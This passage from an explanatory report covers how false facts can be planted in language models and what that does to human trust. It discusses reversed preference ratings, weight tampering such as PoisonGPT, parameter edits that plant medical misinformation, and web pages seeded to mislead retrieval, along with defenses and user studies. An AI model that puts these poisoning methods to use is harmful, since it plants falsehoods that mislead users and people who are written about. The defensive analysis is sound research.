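Here β is a setting of the training method, and the difference is between the numerical features that the model uses to represent each answer. The defense discards the *K* pairs with the largest possible impact, or gives them less weight. Some reversed pairs may remain, but their combined effect on a training step is limited to

K × largest remaining impact ÷ (N − K),

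where *N* is the original number of pairs. With 2,000 pairs, of which at most 200 are bad, that is a ninth of the largest remaining impact. The price is the loss of honest pairs. The developer has to estimate *K*, and a high estimate discards useful ratings even when nobody has attacked.

The team tested the method on three collections of ratings, mostly with simplified models. Discarding pairs helped most when the attack concentrated on high-impact pairs. Two biographies of Halloran that differ only in the year would probably have similar features, so the method would likely keep that pair. Reversing such a pair would also do less harm, but an attacker could compensate by reversing more of them.

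*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a program scores a model's answers by fixed rules, instead of people rating them, there are no outside ratings to corrupt. This suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. But to score an answer about Halloran's birth year, the program would already need the correct year.

### Checking a downloaded model

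Someone who downloads an open-weight model can check that the file is the one its developer published. The developer publishes a hash of the original file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one parameter produces a different code. The developer can also sign the code with a secret key, which lets anyone confirm who issued it.

This check is quick even for a large model, and an altered file has practically no chance of passing. It would have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who compared the file with the real one from EleutherAI. It detects tampering with a fact about Halloran as well as one about the moon landing, because it doesn't depend on which facts were changed. But it confirms only where a file came from, so if a developer unknowingly trained a model on the false biography, that model would still carry a valid signature.

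A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone planted a falsehood either, because people legitimately compress models or fine-tune them for new purposes, and both change the code. A user who needs such a version has to look more closely at what changed.

If a suspect model has the same structure as the original, a program can subtract one set of parameters from the other. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports planting false biomedical facts by altering 1.1 percent of a model's parameters, an effect confirmed with 1,025 false facts. The model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks, so an ordinary test could easily have missed the change. But in a model with seven billion parameters, 1.1 percent is 77 million, and a direct comparison with the original would find them all, though it wouldn't show which facts they affect. Honest fine-tuning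 can also alter many parameters, so the size of the difference is weak evidence of its purpose.

The tester could instead ask both models the same questions. Suppose the original gives 1838, 1852 and 1846 for Halloran, while the copy gives 1852 every time. The tester can see that fine-tuning has turned a varying answer into a fixed one, even without knowing the right year. Fine-tuning on accurate biographies would produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to check each suspicious answer. If only a few facts are corrupt, it could also take tens of thousands of questions to find one. If the original is clean and meets the user's needs, going back to it is easier than searching the copy for errors.

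### Asking the same question again

Most users have neither the training text nor a clean copy of the model to compare, but they can repeat a question. If the model's answers disagree, it is probably guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. *SAC3* (2023) notes that a model can be consistently wrong, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, concludes the same about models that are overconfident about a fact.

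Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They asked four open-weight models science and trivia questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original. They tested several detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on the rest. The table gives the chance that a detector scored a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. The ranges cover all four models and both sets of questions.

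| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among repeated answers | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Reading the model's internal activity | 86–92% | 69–79% |
| The same, plus a second model's activity | 89–95% | 79–88% |

Asking the model the same question repeatedly detected errors very well when the wrong answers varied. On self-consistent errors, it did about as well as chance, and in most cases slightly worse, because the model repeated these errors at least as consistently as it repeated correct answers.

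A successfully planted falsehood would usually fall in the right-hand column. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, which favors a model's most likely answer. If training has given 1852 a probability of 95 percent and spread the remaining 5 percent over many other years, the model would answer 1852 all 15 times in more than 99 percent of such tests at this temperature. But Tan and colleagues studied only natural errors. Planting a falsehood might leave traces in a model's internal activity that natural errors don't, since the probe that Slocum and colleagues used caught most of their implanted falsehoods.

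As models grew, errors that varied when a question was repeated became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Asking a question repeatedly will therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

The bottom row of the table is more encouraging. Different models rarely repeat the same wrong answer. Only 9.6 percent of the questions that produced self-consistent errors in one Qwen model also did so in a large Llama model. Adding a second model's internal activity improved detection, even when that model was small. This requires an extra pass through the second model, and both detectors in the bottom two rows also need training on answers already marked right or wrong.

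For Halloran, the second model needs to be independent, because one trained on the first model's output or on the same false biography might share the error. An independent model probably wouldn't know his birth year either, so its internal activity might show only that the subject is unfamiliar. That would still be a useful warning when the first model answers with complete confidence.

Asking a question repeatedly is also a less reliable check on longer texts, such as a biography with dozens of claims. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model write long answers, then split the answers into separate claims and checked each one with Google searches. They then tested detectors that couldn't search. They scored each detector by averaging its accuracy on true claims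 and on false ones, so guessing scores 50 percent.

Comparing each claim with 20 additional answers scored 69.1 percent on general subjects and 71.9 percent on biographies. Asking the model whether the claim was true did slightly better with a fraction of the computation. Fine-tuning the model to recognize false claims raised the scores to 76.1 and 78.2 percent. Using the probabilities of the words did no better than chance, perhaps because they partly reflect how likely the model was to choose that phrasing.

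Even a detector that is 70 percent accurate can flag more true claims than false ones when most claims are true. In an early sample, Qin and colleagues found 2,394 true claims and 223 false ones. A detector that was right 69.1 percent of the time on each kind would catch about 154 of the false claims and wrongly flag about 740 of the true ones. These errors also arose naturally, without training on hallucinations, and a model that had firmly learned the false date 1852 would probably confirm it when asked.

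### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A model that abstains when it is unsure protects readers without requiring them to repeat a question. This can prevent many natural errors. In the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, abstaining when two answers disagreed cut wrong answers by about two-thirds in three of the four models, but it also removed some right answers and roughly doubled the work per question.

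Developers can also fine-tune the model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. Kang and colleagues found that this works only when the "I don't know" examples match what is unfamiliar to the model.

The timing of abstention training therefore matters. A developer might find unfamiliar questions by asking the model each one several times and checking whether its answers disagree. If the model has already learned the false birth year 1852 for Halloran, it would answer consistently, so the question would seem familiar and the training would leave the false answer alone or even reinforce it. If the developer trains the model to abstain before it learns the false year, it might decline to answer. But someone who later fine-tunes an open-weight copy on invented biographies could undo this, because those examples teach the model to answer.

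Abstention should work better against scattered errors than against a single falsehood the model has learned consistently. A model trained on many contradictory errors about minor surveyors would probably have low confidence in any answer about them, and it could learn to say "I don't know" instead. This would reduce false answers, but it can't restore facts the model has lost.

### Looking the answer up

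Retrieval can supply the right answer even when a model never learned it. It outperformed model editing in tests by Ren and colleagues and by Thede and colleagues, but in both cases the text it searched contained the right answers.

Retrieval from the open web is least reliable for obscure subjects, where it is most needed, because a few false pages can outnumber the correct ones. If a thousand pages give a famous person's birth year correctly and someone adds ten false ones, 99 percent of the pages are still right. Only one page gives Halloran's birth year, so ten false pages would make up 91 percent of the evidence.

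A model could also find the correct page and still not use it. If it had learned 1852, it might treat the 1841 on that page as a mistake, much as the model in the cake experiment kept to its planted oven temperature.

Judging the sources might help more than counting them. A scanned parish register, or a page archived before the false biography appeared, is better evidence than ten recent pages that repeat one another. A model that links to its sources at least lets readers compare them. If the model can't tell which page is right, the safest answer is that the sources disagree. That answer would defeat an attacker who wanted models to give 1852, but not one who only wanted to make them useless for questions about Halloran.

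## What does unreliability on obscure facts do to people's trust?

When a model is unreliable on obscure facts, people may believe its false answers, or they may stop trusting it and disbelieve its true ones. They are more likely to believe false answers about obscure subjects. Someone who asks for Halloran's birth year usually doesn't know it, so 1852 looks as plausible as 1841, and they will probably never come across the right year. People start to disbelieve true answers only after they learn about the model's errors, but their distrust can then spread to subjects the model is reliable on.

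### A good record on familiar subjects

Suppose a user tests a chatbot on subjects she knows well and finds that 95 percent of its answers are right. She assumes it does equally well on obscure subjects, where only 60 percent are right, so she expects 5 errors in every 100 answers and gets 40. Testing it on more familiar subjects would only make her more certain that the 95 percent figure applies to obscure ones too.

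If she learned about the errors and stopped believing the chatbot on obscure subjects, she would avoid 40 false answers but lose 60 true ones. If she stopped believing it on familiar subjects too, she would lose 95 true answers there for every 5 false ones she avoided.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalize from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then estimated again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change. A right answer about Napoleon might therefore do little to raise a user's trust in an answer about Halloran. But she would keep her initial estimate, which could already be too high.

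The researchers then collected 18,972 judgments, mostly on pairs of questions that they expected to change people's minds. They used these to predict which questions people would trust a model to answer. When mistakes had serious consequences, the most capable models could do worse on those questions than weaker models, because a few good answers made people overconfident in them.

### Judging an answer by its wording

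People who don't know the right answer can still look for signs of error in a model's writing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

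People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer higher about 59 or 60 percent of the time, depending on the model. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions that the models answered correctly only about 50 to 63 percent of the time, so people probably overestimate accuracy less in everyday use. But models may be about that accurate on obscure subjects.

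Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it, so a short biography built around 1852 might be more convincing than the year alone.

In the multiple-choice tests, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82 percent of the time. Doubting the model didn't help them much, because they had no better answer. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

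*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found an equally small difference in a much larger experiment. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, which is small by convention. Labeling an answer high-confidence instead of low-confidence changed its rating by about as much as being right did.

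### Whether experience helps

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn through repeated use when a chatbot is unreliable. Participants answered difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, discussed five of them with an assistant, and could then change their answers. In the first four discussions, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. The fifth discussion tested how much trust the assistants had built up, and both kinds could argue for either answer. The table shows how often the assistants persuaded people.

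| | Assistant right in the first four discussions | Assistant wrong in the first four discussions |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback soon stopped following the bad assistant. Those without it didn't learn to tell the two assistants apart, and the researchers treat the assistants in the bottom row as equally persuasive. Someone who asks about minor historical figures usually gets no feedback either.

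The experiment may overstate the effect of a plain wrong date, because the assistants could argue their case for up to five minutes. A one-line hint persuaded fewer people. People also had high trust in the assistants from the start. In a comparison with human advisers, people followed the language model 83 percent of the time and the humans 65 percent.

Other experiments also found that people miss many errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes one that is closer to planting falsehoods. Researchers supplied a model with plausible misinformation, and 77 people used the model to answer quizzes, summarize articles and plan trips. Those who relied on it most often copied whole paragraphs, and accepted false claims even when they hesitated over them. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer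 was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases.

Explanations can help when readers can check the reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 percent of the time. When they saw its explanations, they corrected 47.5 percent of its errors and got 72.5 percent of the questions right. When they saw only its answers, they got 48.5 percent right. But readers can solve an LSAT question using the information it contains, while they can't work out by reasoning whether Halloran was born in 1841 or 1852.

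### When the model expresses doubt

A model's answers could express uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people answering difficult yes-or-no medical questions. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

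Steyvers and colleagues found that people were also better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, but this didn't make their own answers more accurate. Perhaps the warnings were more useful in the medical experiment because participants could consult linked sources, and because anyone who doubts a "yes" can only switch to "no", while a reader who doubts 1852 has dozens of other years to choose from.

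The warnings also depend on the model being unsure when it is wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Training on a chosen falsehood would make that overconfidence worse. If a model has learned to give the false year 1852 with a probability of 95 percent, wording that matched its confidence would make the year sound certain.

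Some ways of showing uncertainty also have unwanted effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking how unsure a model was about individual word fragments made people agree with it more. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer made people less likely to click on links or search the web, apparently because they relied on the display instead.

Readers may already be more careful about obscure subjects. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), people saw ten answers to the same question side by side. One participant said they would probably want to verify an answer about something rare, and would trust the system less if the ten answers often disagreed. Looking for disagreement wouldn't protect a reader if training had taught the model one false answer, such as 1852, because all ten answers would probably agree.

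### After people discover an error

After the first ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right and asked again how much they would trust its responses. Trust in chatbots that had given right and wrong answers differed by only 0.08 standard deviations before participants learned this, and by 1.94 afterward. Among people who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one.

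The question was about the chatbot's responses in general, so one discovered error can lower trust in other answers. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because these participants had seen only one answer and the researchers had just pointed out the error in it. Someone who had received hundreds of useful answers would have more reason to forgive a mistake.

People may also trust a chatbot less in general without changing many of their specific judgments about it. In the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, an answer to one question usually didn't affect what people expected on an unrelated one. A user who learned that a chatbot was wrong about Halloran might give it a lower overall rating but still believe its next answer about cooking.

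People's own accounts suggest that their trust often survives hallucinations. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 49 percent said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust in language models, 20 percent reported a minor loss of trust and 31 percent a significant one. A few seem to have lost trust during the survey, after reading an example of a hallucination. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

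Some participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in areas where they had no knowledge, but relied heavily on it for everyday questions and purchases. This policy is sensible, but it might not protect someone who looked up Halloran out of curiosity and later repeated the answer.

### Whether people use AI less when they trust it less

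Surveys show that many people keep using AI despite seeing errors. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users in May 2025, and 81 percent had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. On average, they rated AI answers 3.14 out of 5 for trustworthiness, slightly above the middle of the scale. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 79 percent used language models at least weekly, although about half of those asked said hallucinations had reduced their trust.

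Despite these figures, distrust may still affect how much people use AI. The American survey excluded anyone who used AI less than once a month, so it would have missed people who had given up on it. Five participants in the German-speaking survey had never used a language model, and some gave mistrust as the reason. Neither survey followed the same people over time, which would be the best way to find out whether losing trust leads people to use AI less.

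People might also keep using a chatbot but check it more. Most seem to check some answers and accept many others, though survey results vary with the question asked. Almost 95 percent of the American users said they sometimes, but not always, verified answers, and only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content, and another by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking it.

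When the American users did check a chatbot's answer, they most often searched online or reviewed its sources. Neither method would help much in checking claims about Halloran if the search or the sources led back to the false biography.

### Who bears the cost

Errors about obscure facts fall mainly on people who ask about them often. In the earlier example, the chatbot was wrong 5 percent of the time on familiar subjects and 40 percent of the time on obscure ones. Someone who asks 2 obscure questions in every 100 would get

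98 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.40 = 5.7

wrong answers. A local historian who asks 80 obscure questions in every 100 would get

20 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.40 = 33.

Both use the same chatbot, and the first user could honestly tell the historian that it is nearly always right. The experiments described here didn't compare such groups, so we can only infer how they differ.

The historian at least knows where to find a parish register. If she publishes 1852 in an article without checking, her article becomes another source for the false year. Readers would have good reason to believe it, because she is an expert on the area.

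Patients with rare diseases could be injured if they believe a false answer about a drug, or if they reject a correct warning because they no longer trust the model. They may find few other sources, and their own doctor may never have treated the disease. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment were only slightly more skeptical of medical answers than of the others.

Speakers of small languages have fewer pages in their own language to check a model's answer against. Models may also be easier to influence in those languages, since Waight and colleagues expect planted or controlled text to matter most where training data is scarce. These speakers are probably no more cautious than other users, because *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found overreliance in more than one language.

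Obscure people may be harmed without ever using a chatbot. If an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and gets a false answer that the applicant was fired from a previous job, the applicant is the person most likely to recognize the error but may never hear about it. A famous person could point to many accurate pages, and would probably have many people ready to complain.

### If people learned that errors had been planted

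Most of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, but its findings about false belief should also apply to planted ones, because until someone discovers an error like 1852, a reader can't tell whether it was accidental or deliberate. People often believed the wrong answers that Warren and colleagues wrote on purpose and the false ones that Jones and colleagues instructed their assistants to argue for.

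The evidence on lost trust is less likely to carry over to planted errors, because people may care about the cause. Warren and colleagues told participants only that an answer was wrong. An accidental error suggests that a model has limited knowledge, whereas a planted one suggests that somebody chose a target and may have chosen others. Researchers could test this by giving people the same wrong answer, telling some that it was an accident and others that it was planted, and measuring how many true answers each group then rejected.

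Losing trust in the model could do more harm than the planted errors. Suppose an attacker has corrupted one in every 10,000 obscure facts, and the model normally gets 60 percent of them right. Someone who rejected all 10,000 answers would lose about 6,000 true ones to avoid one planted error. They would also avoid about 4,000 ordinary errors, but the model already made those before the attack.

Users might instead distrust the attacker. If a developer found the errors quickly, explained what had happened and published a corrected model, users might trust it as much as before. Keeping that trust would be harder when the errors concerned obscure facts, because the developer could rarely show that it had found them all.

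Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an advice column from October 2026, answers a journalist's question about planted text and discusses a reported campaign to make chatbots more favorable to Israel. As such reports spread, people may find it easier to dismiss a true but unwelcome answer as planted. Someone who only wanted to reduce trust in a model might not need to corrupt it. A believable claim to have done so could have much the same effect, and a developer would struggle to disprove it.
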